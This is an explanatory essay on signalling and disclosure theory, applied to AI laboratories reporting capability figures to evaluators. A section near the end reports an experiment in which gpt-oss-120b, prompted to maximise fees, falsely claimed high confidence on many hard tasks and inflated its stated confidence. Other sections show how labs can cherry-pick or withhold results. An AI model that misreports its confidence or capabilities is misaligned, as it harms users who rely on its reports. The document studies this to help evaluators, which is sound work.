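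Knowing its own ability can also help a sender communicate. In the model with density (1 + stx)/2 and two states, Ottaviani and Sørensen show that an informative equilibrium exists for any prior when the sender knows its ability (Proposition 7). If only the most able senders contradict a strong prior, a sender who contradicts it gains a good reputation even when the prior turns out to be right.

The truthful equilibrium of Hörner and Onuchic does not contradict Proposition 1, because their speakers want the judge to choose them and don't care about her belief for its own sake. The equilibrium still holds if priors are non-uniform, if one speaker starts with a better reputation, or if the expert is imperfectly informed.

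The judge's reward for extreme claims can be large. If her own signal can be off by up to 0.5 and both claims fit her information, then under one suitable rule she chooses a speaker at the very end of the scale five times in six. A regulator who reads only one laboratory's report doesn't have to choose between two claims that both fit.

### When only the evaluator lacks a prior

An evaluator may know almost nothing about a new system, while the laboratory has already watched training runs and tested earlier versions. As in the earlier case of differing priors, if the evaluator takes the report for a raw measurement, the laboratory sends her its best estimate, 2.4, instead of the measurement, 3. It also reports 2.4 if she commits in advance to scoring the error of the published number.

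She then has the right estimate but is less confident in it than she should be, because she thinks the figure has the test's error variance of 1, when its real variance is 0.8. She also overrates the laboratory's test, because part of the figure's accuracy came from the laboratory's prior.

This assumes the laboratory's prior is sound. Suppose it expects 20 hours based on its earlier systems, but the new system can handle 40. Its measurements will average 40 hours, while its best estimates will average 36. An evaluator with no expectations of her own cannot correct this error, even though the laboratory reported exactly what it believed. She would do better with the raw measurement if the new system departs from the trend of the earlier ones.

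A laboratory is tempted to shade its report because of its own prior, not the evaluator's. A laboratory with no prior expectation therefore does best to report what it measured, even if the evaluator expects 20 hours. So an evaluator's lack of prior information does little to secure honest reporting unless the sender also lacks it.

Different priors matter less when the sender observes the state exactly. *Quadratic Signaling with Prior Mismatch at an Encoder and Decoder* (Kazıklı, Sarıtaş and colleagues, 2021) studies two parties who both want the receiver's action to be as close as possible to the state but start from different priors. It proves that fully informative cheap-talk equilibria exist if the same sets of states have probability zero under both priors. Once the sender has revealed the state, both priors lead to the same estimate. The condition would fail if one party's prior were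 uniform between 1 and 100 hours and the other's were normal, because the normal prior gives some probability to lengths above 100 hours.

Measurement error brings the disagreement back, even when the laboratory only wants the evaluator to be right. After measuring 26 hours, the laboratory wants her to believe 24.8. But her prior is flat, so she would believe 26 if she knew the measurement. If she also knows how the laboratory shades its reports, she will undo the shading, and the laboratory will want to shade them again.

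### An experiment with nested balls

*Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, 2022) tested the reputational theory in a laboratory experiment with 94 participants. The state was the colour of a ball's hidden core, blue or orange, and the reporter saw only the colour of its shell. In an informative urn, the shell's colour always matched the core's, and in an uninformative urn, the two were unrelated. Each ball was equally likely to come from either urn, and neither the reporter nor the evaluator knew which.

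A reporter who saw a blue shell had to report blue, but one who saw an orange shell could report either colour. The evaluator then saw the report and the core, and stated the probability that the urn was informative. The reporter's pay was proportional to that probability, while a scoring rule rewarded the evaluator for accuracy. Participants played 64 rounds with changing partners.

The treatments varied the share of balls with blue cores. With 60% blue cores, a reporter who sees an orange shell should think the core is orange with probability two-thirds, and honest reporting is an equilibrium. With 80% blue cores, a reporter who sees an orange shell should still think the core is more likely to be blue, with probability 57%, and the only equilibrium is to always report blue. The theory allows an honest equilibrium when up to 75% of the balls have blue cores.

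Among experienced participants, reporters chose the honest plan 49% of the time in the 60% treatment and 37% in the 80% treatment. The difference is statistically significant and in the predicted direction, but about half of the plans were dishonest even in the 60% treatment, where honesty could be an equilibrium. About 41% of reporters mostly misreported in both treatments, 30% were mostly honest in both, and only 15% switched between treatments as the theory predicts. Meloso and colleagues suggest that a dislike of lying may explain why some reporters stayed honest when lying would have benefited them.

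Evaluators made a mistake that the theory does not predict. If a reporter says blue and the core is orange, the evaluator should be more lenient when misreporting is common, because the reporter may have received a correct signal and misreported it. Given how reporters actually behaved, evaluators should have put the chance of an informative urn at 40% in the 60% treatment and 44% in the 80% treatment. Their average assessments were 35% and 30%.

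Evaluators behaved as if reporters were more honest in the 80% treatment, although reporters were less honest there. Meloso and colleagues show that this behavior is consistent with evaluators mistaking accuracy for honesty. When most cores are blue, a reporter who always says blue is usually accurate.

The evaluators' behaviour also affected how much reporters gained from honesty. Honesty raised a reporter's expected assessment by only 2.4 percentage points in the 60% treatment, whereas misreporting raised it by 10.4 in the 80% treatment. To test whether distrust was discouraging honesty, the experimenters gave 47 other participants a computerized evaluator that accepted every report as true. The share of honest plans rose by 17 percentage points in the 60% treatment, to about two-thirds, and did not change detectably in the 80% treatment. Reporters behaved the same way with human evaluators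 as with computerized ones that started with no assumptions and learned from experience.

The experiment supports the claim that a less informative prior makes honesty more common, but it also shows that honesty depends heavily on trust. It did not test an even split of blue and orange cores, the closest two-state equivalent of a flat prior.

### What professional forecasters do

High forecasts tend to turn out too low when forecasters shade, giving their own signals too little weight, and too high when they exaggerate, giving them too much. A lack of correlation between forecasts and their errors doesn't prove honesty, because it occurs both with honest best estimates and with the vague reports of the reputational equilibrium.

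Most of the studies that Ottaviani and Sørensen reviewed in 2006 found that forecasts were exaggerated, which fits their contest theory better than simple shading. Michael Keane and David Runkle had questioned the statistical significance of such findings, because forecasters share many of the same errors and so provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. According to Ottaviani and Sørensen, later work that allowed for these shared errors still found strong exaggeration in analysts' earnings forecasts.

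The pattern varies. *Do US Macroeconomic Forecasters Exaggerate their Differences?* (Clements, 2015) found that forecasters of annual output growth and inflation tend to exaggerate their differences, except at the shortest horizon, where they tend to herd. Public information is usually best at that horizon, so herding there would fit the reputational pull. But Marinovic and colleagues cite research in which security analysts herd more at longer horizons. They also report that less experienced analysts herd more, which would make sense if those analysts still have a reputation to earn.

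Overshooting need not be strategic, since a forecaster who sincerely overrates her own information will also give it too much weight. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) cites a finding by Bordalo and colleagues that individual forecasters typically overreact to news while the average forecast underreacts. Both can happen at once because each forecaster has only part of the news and the average is slow to reflect all of it.

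Gemmi and Valchev (2026), in *Biased surveys*, provide the best evidence for a strategic explanation. They find that professional forecasters overreact to information that only they have and underreact to information that everyone has, as they would if they wanted to stand out from the crowd. The bias does not appear in forecasts made without strategic incentives, which overconfidence alone cannot easily explain.

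Strategy is unlikely to explain all of the overreaction, however. *Overreaction and Forecast Horizon* (Halperin and Mazlish, 2025) uses average expectations from 89 countries and finds more overreaction at longer horizons. A wish to differ from the average does not readily explain why the average itself overreacts, so some of the overreaction probably comes from how forecasters form their beliefs.

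An experiment can distinguish these explanations more clearly. *Determinants of Professional Forecasting* (Hack, Pavlova and Rostam-Afschar, 2025) designs one in which a random subset of forecasters of German GDP growth learn what share of the others gave a lower forecast than theirs in the previous round. Forecasters who then move towards the crowd may be herding, or may have learned something from it. A move away from the crowd would be much harder to explain without a wish to stand out.

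## When the sender wants to be thought more or less capable

A flat prior can keep a laboratory honest if the laboratory only wants to look accurate, but not if it wants its system to seem more or less capable than it is. What the evaluator can still learn then depends on how strong that wish is and on whether the laboratory loses anything by lying.

To keep the arithmetic short, we assume from here on that the laboratory measures the task length x exactly. If the measurement had some error, the laboratory's best estimate would replace x.

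### A sender who always wants a higher belief

Suppose the laboratory can send any report, true or false, without penalty, and always wants the evaluator's estimate to be higher, however capable the system is. *Cheap Talk*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Smith, gives a short proof that the report then cannot change her estimate. If two reports led her to different estimates, every laboratory would send the one that led to the higher estimate, including those whose systems deserve the lower one. All the reports that laboratories send in equilibrium must therefore lead to the same estimate, the prior mean. The proof does not depend on the shape of the prior.

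An uninformative report leaves the evaluator worse off when her prior is flat. With the peaked prior around 20 hours, her estimate is typically off by about 4 hours. With a uniform prior from 1 to 100 hours, her estimate is 50.5 hours, with a standard deviation of about 29. With an improper prior, she has no estimate because the prior has no mean.

Taking the report at face value is also riskier under a flat prior. Suppose a laboratory whose system can do 30 hours reports 100, and the evaluator treats this as an honest measurement with a standard deviation of 2 hours. With a flat prior, her estimate is 100 hours. With the peaked prior, it would be 84, and she would probably also wonder why the reported figure was 80 hours above what she expected.

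Messages can still carry information that leaves the estimate unchanged. In an example adapted from Smith, the evaluator has the uniform prior from 1 to 100 hours, and a laboratory truthfully says whether the task length lies in the middle half of that range or outside it. The estimate is 50.5 hours either way, so the laboratory has nothing to gain from lying or from telling the truth. If it cared even slightly about how uncertain the evaluator was, it would always send the same message.

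A report on more than one quantity can be more informative. Wolitzky describes an example by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and a buyer will take at most one. Each good, and the option of not buying, is worth a random amount between 0 and 1 to the buyer. The seller wants to make a sale but doesn't care which good it sells, so it can't credibly praise both goods, but it can credibly say which one is better. Doing so raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. A laboratory might likewise be honest about whether its system is better at programming or at writing, even if its claims about the system's overall ability are worthless. Wolitzky questions whether equilibria that rest on a sender's indifference are robust, because a slight private preference between the outcomes could determine the message instead.

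### A limited wish to exaggerate

A laboratory may want to seem somewhat better than it is, but not so much better that customers are soon disappointed. Crawford and Sobel's 1982 model covers this case. In its best-known version, the evaluator wants her estimate to equal x, while the laboratory wants it to equal x + b, where b is the laboratory's bias. Each side's loss is the squared difference between her estimate and the estimate that side wants. The prior on x is uniform from 0 to L hours.

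Honest reporting is not an equilibrium for any positive b, because if the evaluator believed a laboratory's reports, the laboratory would add b to its figure. But a laboratory can credibly place its system in a broad interval. Suppose the only messages are "short", "medium" and "long", and the evaluator takes the midpoint of an interval as her estimate for each. A laboratory with a short-task system would like to seem slightly better, but saying "medium" would usually make her estimate higher than the laboratory wants.

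A laboratory exactly on the boundary between two intervals must be indifferent between the two messages. Its preferred estimate, b above the boundary, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints. If the lower interval has length l and the upper one length u, the halfway point is (u − l)/4 above the boundary. Setting this equal to b gives u = l + 4b, so each interval is 4b longer than the one below it.

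If the shortest interval has length w, then N intervals have a total length of Nw + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal L. Since w must be positive, N intervals fit only if

2N(N − 1)b < L.

There is an equilibrium for every N up to the largest one that fits. After the report, the average remaining variance is

L²/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is the variance that N equal intervals would leave, and the second is the extra variance from the actual intervals being unequal in length.

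If b = 1 and L = 24, three intervals fit, with lengths of 4, 8 and 12 hours, and the evaluator's estimates are 2, 8 and 18 hours. The variance falls from 48 to 8. If b is still 1 but L = 240, eleven intervals fit, and the variance falls from 4,800 to about 80.

| Range L (hours) | Most intervals | Variance before | Variance after | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 100% |
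| 24 | 3 | 48 | 8 | 17% |
| 240 | 11 | 4,800 | 80 | 1.7% |
| 2,400 | 35 | 480,000 | 800 | 0.17% |

With a wider prior, the report thus removes a larger share of the evaluator's uncertainty but leaves more of it in absolute terms. When L is large, the remaining variance is close to bL/3, compared with a prior variance of L²/12. An evaluator with a range of 240 hours learns far more from the report than one with a range of 24, but her final estimate is typically off by about 9 hours instead of 3. If the range is no longer than 4b, the report conveys nothing, although she has little left to learn.

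In these equilibria the laboratory's bias doesn't raise the evaluator's estimates on average, because she knows about the bias and corrects for it. Wolitzky shows that the laboratory's expected loss is the remaining variance plus b², so both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals. The laboratory would be better off if it could commit to honesty.

When a laboratory wants to seem more capable, its reports are vaguer toward the top of the scale. With L = 240, the shortest interval, at the bottom, covers less than 2 hours, and the longest, at the top, covers about 42 hours. Smith notes that a firm in this model gives more precise information when it performs poorly. The laboratory can be quite exact about a weak system because few laboratories with stronger systems would want theirs mistaken for it. If a laboratory wants to seem less capable, its reports are most precise at the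 top of the scale.

Because of this unevenness, the improper prior on the whole line rules out informative reports here, although it supports honest reporting under a reputational motive. Each interval is 4b shorter than the one above it, so there can be only finitely many intervals below any given one. The lowest would have to stretch to minus infinity, and a flat prior gives such an interval no mean. The same problem builds up as a bounded range gets longer. With b = 1, the interval containing the midpoint of the range is about 30 hours long when L = 240 and about 97 when L = 2,400.

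### Coarse choices and several audiences

A directional motive does less damage when only a few states are possible. Suppose everyone knows that the task length is either 10 or 40 hours. If it is 10, an honest report leaves the evaluator's estimate b hours below what the laboratory wants, while a false report of 40 puts it 30 − b hours above. The laboratory therefore tells the truth if b is less than 15, whatever the prior probabilities. As in the reputational model, the laboratory is honest only because even the smallest possible lie is large, and Wolitzky notes that honesty eventually fails as the possible states get closer together.

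But Smith shows that a biased sender can shift the evaluator's action when she has only two to choose from. Suppose task lengths are uniform from 0 to 24 hours, and a customer would adopt any system whose task length she expects to exceed 12 hours. The laboratory wants her to adopt any system above 11. In equilibrium it recommends every system above 11 hours, and she follows the recommendation because those systems average 17.5 hours. She adopts some systems between 11 and 12 hours that she would reject if she knew their true task lengths.

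Opposing motives can make a public report more informative. Smith presents a 1994 model by Gigler in which a firm must raise money before it competes with a rival. The firm wants investors to expect high demand and the rival to expect low demand. A private message to either audience can't change that audience's behaviour, for the same reason as in the babbling result. A public message can convey a range for demand if the amount of money the firm needs is neither too small nor too large. A laboratory whose report reaches both customers and a regulator might face a similar trade-off, but that wouldn't help an evaluator if one motive were much stronger than the other.

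### When lying is costly

Pure cheap talk is an extreme assumption, because a laboratory that publishes a false figure may be fined or sued, or may simply dislike lying. In *Truth and Deception*, Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026) credit Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) and a later paper by Kartik with first combining cheap talk and lying costs. With these costs, laboratories can use inflated language that an informed evaluator can decode.

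Suppose that the laboratory still wants the estimate to be x + b, that publishing m adds k(m − x)² to its loss, and that the scale has no upper limit. If the evaluator always subtracts b/k from the published figure, the laboratory minimizes its loss by adding exactly b/k to the true length. With b = 1 and k = 0.1, every laboratory adds 10 hours and the evaluator subtracts them, so a published 40 means 30. She learns the true length exactly, whereas under cheap talk she would learn only an interval.

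The lying cost makes this possible, and the equilibrium holds whether the evaluator's prior is flat or a peaked normal. She must know b and k, however. If she believed the reported 40, she would be wrong by 10 hours. Inflation also grows as k shrinks. If k were 0.01, every laboratory would add 100 hours.

A scale with an upper limit causes another problem. If the score is a percentage, laboratories near 100% have no higher number to publish. Bertomeu and Cheynel note that such a bound may prevent full revelation, because the most capable senders have no message left that would set them apart.

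### An uncertain motive and a vague prior

So far the evaluator has known how much the laboratory wants to exaggerate. Fischer and Verrecchia published a model in 2000 in which she doesn't, and Bertomeu and Cheynel extend it in an appendix. In a simplified version, the laboratory's payoff is

r × (the evaluator's estimate) − (c/2)(m − x)²,

where r is its taste for a high estimate and c is the cost of lying. The taste varies between laboratories with variance σr², and the evaluator does not observe it. Both r and x are normal and independent of each other.

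Suppose that one extra hour in the report raises her estimate by β hours. An extra hour is then worth βr to the laboratory, and the marginal cost of lying is c times the amount of inflation. The laboratory sets the two equal and publishes

m = x + βr/c.

She can subtract the average inflation, but not the part that comes from this particular laboratory's taste. That part is noise with variance β²σr²/c². If her prior variance is σ², Bayes' rule gives the weight she should put on the report as

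β = σ²/(σ² + β²σr²/c²).

β appears on both sides because the laboratory inflates more when she gives the report more weight, and the added noise makes the report deserve less weight.

With σr = c = 1, the solution is β = 0.68 when σ² = 1 and β = 0.99 when σ² = 100. An evaluator with a vaguer prior relies more on the report because she has little other information, and this encourages more inflation. If the average taste is 1, the average laboratory adds 0.68 hours in the first case and 0.99 in the second.

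Both evaluators are right on average, but a laboratory with an unusually strong taste for being thought capable can mislead the one with the wide prior more. If its taste is one unit above average, it adds an extra β/c to the figure it publishes, and the evaluator raises her estimate by a fraction β of that extra. The evaluator with the narrow prior then overestimates the laboratory's system by 0.47 hours on average, and the one with the wide prior by 0.98 hours.

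The remaining variance is σ²(1 − β), which is 0.32 under the narrow prior and 0.97 under the wide one. As with cheap talk, the wider prior leaves a smaller share of the uncertainty but a larger amount. But here, as the prior flattens and β approaches 1, the remaining variance approaches a ceiling of σr²/c². An evaluator with no prior information could therefore still estimate the task length, with an error that depends only on the cost of lying and on how unsure she is about the motive.

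She therefore benefits more than a well-informed evaluator from stronger penalties and from knowing the laboratory's motive. Raising c from 1 to 2 reduces the remaining variance from 0.97 to 0.25 under the wide prior, and from 0.32 to 0.15 under the narrow one. If c stays at 1 and the standard deviation of the taste is 3, the remaining variance under the wide prior is 7.2. An evaluator who has never dealt with a laboratory may know as little about its motive as about its system.

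### Lying without deceiving

If everyone knows that a laboratory adds 10 hours to its figures, the published figures are false but mislead nobody. Following earlier work by Joel Sobel, Bertomeu and Cheynel separate lying from deception and give each its own penalty. They measure lying as the distance between the report and the one that an agreed language prescribes, and deception as the distance between the evaluator's resulting belief and the sender's own.

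The agreed language is imperfect. For example, a standard protocol might score a system at 34 hours when the laboratory has good reason to think the right figure is 30. The laboratory knows both figures, and Bertomeu and Cheynel call the gap between them language noise. In their main model, the evaluator knows how much the laboratory wants the evaluator's belief to be high, but doesn't know this gap.

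If the laboratory's payoff includes a penalty for lying but none for deception, it publishes the protocol's figure plus a constant. A larger penalty reduces the constant but makes the report no more informative, because all the language noise remains. A penalty for deception gives the laboratory a reason to filter out the noise.

Suppose the task length and the language noise both have variance 1, the noise averages zero, and the weight on lying is 1. With no weight on deception, the evaluator's remaining variance is 0.5 and the laboratory adds 0.5 hours on average. With a weight of 10 on deception, the remaining variance falls to about 0.01, but the laboratory adds 0.91 hours on average. The laboratory inflates a more informative report more because the evaluator gives it more weight, so each added hour raises her belief further.

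As the cost of lying approaches zero while deception stays costly, the report approaches full revelation and the inflation grows without bound. In the same example, with a weight of 1 on deception and 0.01 on lying, the laboratory adds 99 hours on average and the evaluator can infer the true length almost exactly. If the cost of lying is exactly zero, the linear equilibrium becomes babbling, and only interval reports like those of Crawford and Sobel can inform her. Bertomeu and Cheynel caution against taking the limit literally and add that a sender who faced such large costs would probably refuse to report if it could.

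They conclude that, with separate penalties for deception and literal untruth, the way to approach full revelation with the lowest expected penalty for the sender is to punish deception severely and tolerate some literal untruth. If the penalties can also depend on whether a statement is both false and misleading, the sender's expected penalty can fall almost to zero.

These results are less useful to an evaluator who never learns the truth. In the main model, the deception penalty depends on how her belief compares with the sender's. If a court can see only the report and the protocol's figure, it can't tell strategic distortion from language noise. Bertomeu and Cheynel prove that the penalty then no longer makes linear reports more informative. Smith notes that a plaintiff must also show that she relied on a statement and lost money, and an investor who saw through the exaggeration did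 not rely on it. A lawsuit may therefore do little to deter exaggeration that everyone expects.

### An AI agent that reports its own confidence

The sender can also be the AI system itself. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies an AI agent that tells a user how confident it is before she decides whether to give it a task. In the paper's experiments, a completed task is worth 1 to her. She can do it herself for an effort of 0.5 and be sure of success, or pay the agent 0.1 and risk failure, so she should delegate if the agent's chance of success is above 60%. That chance is 85% on an easy task and 15% on a hard one. The agent knows whether the task is easy or hard, and reports either high or low confidence.

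The user does not know whether the agent is honest or how capable it is, meaning how often its tasks are easy. An honest agent always reports truthfully. A strategic agent maximizes its fees over two rounds. It earns the fee whenever the user delegates, even if it then fails. The user sees the outcome only if she delegates.

Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting by strategic agents is not an equilibrium in either round. In the last round, a strategic agent no longer has a reason to protect its reputation. In the first round, suppose the user expects even strategic agents to be honest. She then believes that agents claim high confidence only when the task is easy, so if an agent makes that claim and fails, she blames the 15% chance of bad luck. An agent with a hard task can therefore claim high confidence, collect the fee and keep its reputation.

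The proof covers the two-round game for any prior that leaves both the sender's honesty and capability uncertain. An even prior therefore does not protect the user, although it would support honest reports in the two-state game where the sender wants to look accurate.

In equilibrium, strategic agents bluff by claiming high confidence on hard tasks. If the user delegates only after a high report and would still trust the agent after a failed task, a strategic agent claims high confidence on every task. If she would stop trusting it after one failure, and it cares enough about the second round, it bluffs on only some of the hard tasks. An agent can also understate its confidence so that she turns it down and never sees it fail. But strategic agents do this on easy tasks only if she believes that honest agents are in the minority, and they then also overstate their confidence on some hard tasks.

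Arghal and colleagues gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025. The prompt gave the model its true chance of success, so any false report was deliberate. It also described the payoffs and the user's beliefs, told the model that it was strategic, and instructed it to maximize its total payoff. The experiment covered 25 combinations of beliefs about honesty and capability, each with four weights on the first round relative to the second. Sampling the model 20 times for each kind of task in each of these 100 situations produced 3,999 valid reports.

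The model claimed high confidence on 98% of the easy tasks and on 56% of the hard ones, which it knew it would probably fail. Its rate of bluffing rose by about 15 percentage points as the user's belief in its honesty rose from 10% to 90%, and the user's belief in its capability had about the same effect.

The model bluffed less often than it should have to maximize its payoff. Where the theory predicts a bluff on every hard task, it bluffed on 72% of them. Honesty did not seem to be the reason, since when it predicted different payoffs for the two reports, it chose the one with the higher payoff 95% of the time. But it underestimated how likely the user was to delegate, putting the chance at 68% on average when she was certain to.

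In another test, the model had to estimate its chances of correctly answering 478 multiple-choice mathematics questions. When asked directly, it stated an average confidence of 82% and answered 73% of the questions correctly. Inside the game, its stated confidence rose to 86% and its accuracy fell to 67%. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right, as the gap in average confidence between correct and incorrect answers shrank from 29 to 14 percentage points.

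These results show that a model can misreport strategically when a prompt gives it a reason to. They come from a single model and do not measure how often a model would misreport without being told that it was strategic. The prompt's wording also mattered. Under another prompt for the same game, the model claimed high confidence on 86% of the hard tasks.

Arghal and colleagues then calculated how much a user would lose because of the model's behaviour. They did not test real users, and they assumed that the mix of honest and strategic agents matched the user's beliefs. A user who took every report at face value would lose 68% of the gains she would have made from delegating to honest agents, and 85% under the prompt that produced the most manipulation.

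A user who knew exactly how the agent distorted its reports would still lose about 48% of the gains, because about 71% of this loss comes from information that the reports no longer contain. If a laboratory adds the same 10 hours to every figure, an evaluator who knows this can subtract them. But if an agent gives the same report for easy and hard tasks, she can't tell the tasks apart.

A larger share of capable agents reduces the damage but doesn't remove it. If every agent were strategic and bluffed as often as the model did, a user who trusted the reports would benefit from having an agent only if more than 64% of agents were capable. If all of them were capable, she would still lose 36% of the gains.

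## Withholding and selecting results

A laboratory can mislead an evaluator by leaving out results it dislikes, even if auditors check every number it publishes. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) study senders who must tell the truth but may withhold some of it. In Milgrom's example, a salesman who earns a commission has data about his product. He may report or conceal any item but can't misreport it, because the buyer can check it in a demonstration or the law requires truthful advertising.

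The laboratory again wants the evaluator's estimate to be as high as possible, and it measures x exactly. Under cheap talk it could not change her estimate, but if its reports must be true, it may end up revealing everything.

### How silence gives the result away

Suppose task lengths are uniformly distributed from 1 to 100 hours, and the evaluator knows that each laboratory has measured its system. If she treats silence as neutral, she will estimate 50.5 hours for a laboratory that doesn't publish. Every laboratory with a longer task length will then publish it. Those that stay silent will average 25.75 hours, so she should lower her estimate to that. But then laboratories between 25.75 and 50.5 hours also do better to publish, and she must lower her estimate again.

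Each round halves the distance between her estimate and 1 hour. After ten rounds, the estimate is about 1.1 hours. The process, which economists call unravelling, stops only when she assumes that a laboratory that publishes nothing has the worst possible system. Every laboratory with a result above 1 hour then publishes it, and a laboratory at exactly 1 hour is indifferent between publishing and withholding.

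The same reasoning applies to vague statements. A laboratory might truthfully say that its system can do tasks of "at least 20 hours". The evaluator should take this to mean 20, since a laboratory with a 40-hour system could have said "at least 40".

Milgrom gives a short proof, which he describes as essentially Grossman's. A laboratory can always publish x itself, so it will choose a different report only if that report leads to an estimate at least as high as x. Therefore, no system is underestimated. But a Bayesian evaluator's estimates are correct on average, so no system can be overestimated either. The proof works for any prior that has a mean.

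Verification also removes the babbling equilibrium, in which the buyer ignores every report. Milgrom rejects this outcome because a buyer shown a precise, verified figure would use it. He therefore requires the buyer to respond sensibly to every possible report, including those she does not expect. Under cheap talk, babbling survives this requirement because an unverified figure need not mean anything.

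A laboratory that wants to exaggerate only up to a point also reveals everything. *Lies and consequences* (Balbuzanov, 2019) cites a 1997 proof of this by Seidmann and Winter for senders with Crawford and Sobel's preferences. In the earlier example with a bias of 1 hour and a range of 240, cheap talk left a variance of about 80. If the laboratory could withhold results but not falsify them, the remaining variance would be zero.

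Balbuzanov's own model allows false reports, which the evaluator detects only with some known probability. Full revelation can still be an equilibrium when that probability is below one half, but if reports must be precise, this requires a bias no larger than a quarter of the range.

### What unravelling requires

The evaluator must know which way the laboratory wants to push her estimate. Suppose half of all laboratories want a high estimate and half want a low one, and she can't tell them apart. In equilibrium, her estimate stays at 50.5 hours when a laboratory reports nothing. Laboratories that want to seem capable hide results below 50.5, those that want to seem less capable hide results above it, and half of all results stay hidden.

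Full disclosure also requires that publishing not harm the laboratory, as it might if a detailed result helped a rival. If the evaluator's prior over task lengths is uniform from zero upward, and publishing harms a laboratory as much as a 5-hour drop in the evaluator's estimate, laboratories with systems below 10 hours stay silent. Their systems average 5 hours, so the evaluator assigns 5 hours to any silent laboratory. A laboratory with a 10-hour system does equally well by publishing, since 10 hours minus the 5-hour harm is also 5. Under this uniform prior, the range of withheld results is twice the harm from publishing, provided the prior covers a wider range than that.

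The evaluator also needs a worst value to assume. Task length has one, because it can't be less than zero, but the logarithm of task length has no lower bound, and neither do some test scores. Milgrom notes that if some permitted report has no worst interpretation, no equilibrium exists. Whatever finite estimate the evaluator assigned to silent laboratories, all the laboratories below it would stay silent, and their average would be lower than the estimate.

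A normal prior has this problem as well as a flat one, because it has no lower bound either. With the peaked prior around 20 hours, her estimate after silence would fall from 20 to 16.8, then to 14.5, 12.7 and 11.1, and eventually below zero. With an improper prior on the whole line, she can't even start, because such a prior has no mean.

Milgrom avoids the difficulty in another version of his model by adding minus infinity as a possible value. An evaluator could likewise treat silence as worse than any score, and every laboratory with a score would then publish it. But she would have no usable estimate for a laboratory that stays silent for another reason.

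Knowing that task length can't fall below zero hours doesn't help a regulator when a laboratory wants to seem less capable. If the laboratory withheld its result, she would have to assume the highest possible task length, and she may not know of any upper limit.

### A laboratory that may have no result

Milgrom's buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." This is a strong assumption, because a laboratory can prove that it has a result by publishing it but can't easily prove that it has none. Dye (1985) analysed a manager who might have no information to disclose. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) developed the model further.

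Suppose the laboratory has a result with probability p, and that the state is uniform from 0 to L hours whether or not it has one. It publishes only results above some threshold T. Two groups of laboratories are then silent. The first, a fraction 1 − p of the total, has no result, and its systems average L/2. The second, a fraction pT/L, is hiding a result, and its systems average T/2. The evaluator's estimate after silence is the weighted average of the two, and a laboratory exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between that estimate and its own result:

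[(1 − p) · L/2 + (pT/L) · T/2] / [(1 − p) + pT/L] = T.

The solution is

T = L√(1 − p)/(1 + √(1 − p)).

The overall chance of silence is √(1 − p), which is much higher than the chance that the laboratory has no result.

| Probability of a result | Part of the range withheld | Chance of silence | Silent laboratories that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 9% | 10% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 24% | 32% | 68% |
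| 0.5 | 41% | 71% | 29% |

Even a little doubt about whether a laboratory has a result helps weak laboratories considerably. With p = 0.9 and L = 100, the evaluator's estimate after silence is 24 hours. This benefits laboratories that are hiding results, whose systems average 12 hours, and hurts those that have no result, whose systems average 50. On average, the evaluator is left with 23% of her prior variance, compared with 10% if every laboratory with a result published it.

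The threshold is proportional to L, so a wider prior lets the laboratory withhold a wider range of results. An evaluator with a wider prior also gives more credit to a laboratory that reports nothing. With p = 0.9, a laboratory that measured 30 hours publishes its result if L = 100, because the threshold is 24 hours. If L = 200, the threshold is 48 hours and the laboratory withholds the same result. As L grows, any given result eventually falls below the threshold.

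A peaked prior limits this credit. Under the normal prior with a mean of 20 hours and a standard deviation of 4, the threshold at p = 0.9 is 16.4 hours, and laboratories hide the results below it, which are about 18% of the total. An equilibrium exists even though the prior has no lower bound, because the laboratories without results keep the average of the silent group from falling indefinitely.

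With an improper prior, the evaluator again has no definite estimate when the laboratory reports nothing. For a test score with no floor or ceiling, the two sequences of uniform priors that earlier gave different expected payoffs also move the threshold for publishing in opposite directions. With priors from −n to n², the threshold rises without limit as n grows, so the laboratory eventually hides any given score. With priors from −n² to n, the threshold falls without limit, so the laboratory eventually publishes any given score.

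Outside news can lead laboratories to publish results they had withheld. Suppose p = 0.9 and L = 100, and an unexpected study then shows that no system of this kind can do tasks longer than 50 hours. The threshold falls from 24 hours to 12. Laboratories with results between 12 and 24 hours now publish them, because the evaluator now expects something worse. Jung and Kwon point out that this kind of disclosure, which shows that matters are not as bad as investors feared, can reveal that the manager had been withholding information.

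### The best of many runs

A laboratory with several results can choose which one to publish. Suppose it can no longer measure x exactly, and it runs the same test ten times on a system with a true task length of 30 hours. Each run has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 hours. On average, the highest of the ten results exceeds the true length by about 1.54 standard deviations, which puts it at about 33.1 hours. The laboratory can publish that result with a complete and accurate record of the run that produced it.

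A laboratory that cared only about its reputation and had a flat prior would instead publish the average of the ten runs, which is its best estimate.

An evaluator who knows the number of runs can correct for the selection. With a flat prior, she subtracts 3.1 hours from the published figure. Her estimate then has a standard deviation of about 1.2 hours, compared with 2 hours for a single unselected run. It is more precise because the highest of ten results also tells her that the other nine were no higher. If she had the average of all ten, the standard deviation would be 0.6 hours.

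Milgrom studies a related case, in which the buyer can take in only k of the salesman's N pieces of data. If the data are independent given the product's quality, and a higher value is always better news about that quality, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman shows the k most favourable pieces. The buyer assumes each of the others is no better than the worst one she has seen. Suppose a laboratory has run twenty comparable benchmarks and has room to show five. The average of the best five will exceed the average of all twenty by about 1.2 standard deviations, and a buyer who knows twenty were run can allow for this.

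If the evaluator does not know N, the laboratory can gain by running more tests than she expects, but the expected gain grows slowly. The best of a hundred runs exceeds the true length by about 2.51 standard deviations on average, so an evaluator who assumes ten runs when there were a hundred would overestimate the system by about 1.9 hours. Milgrom suggests treating N as random and unverifiable but does not pursue the idea. Dye's model is the simplest case, in which N is either zero or one.

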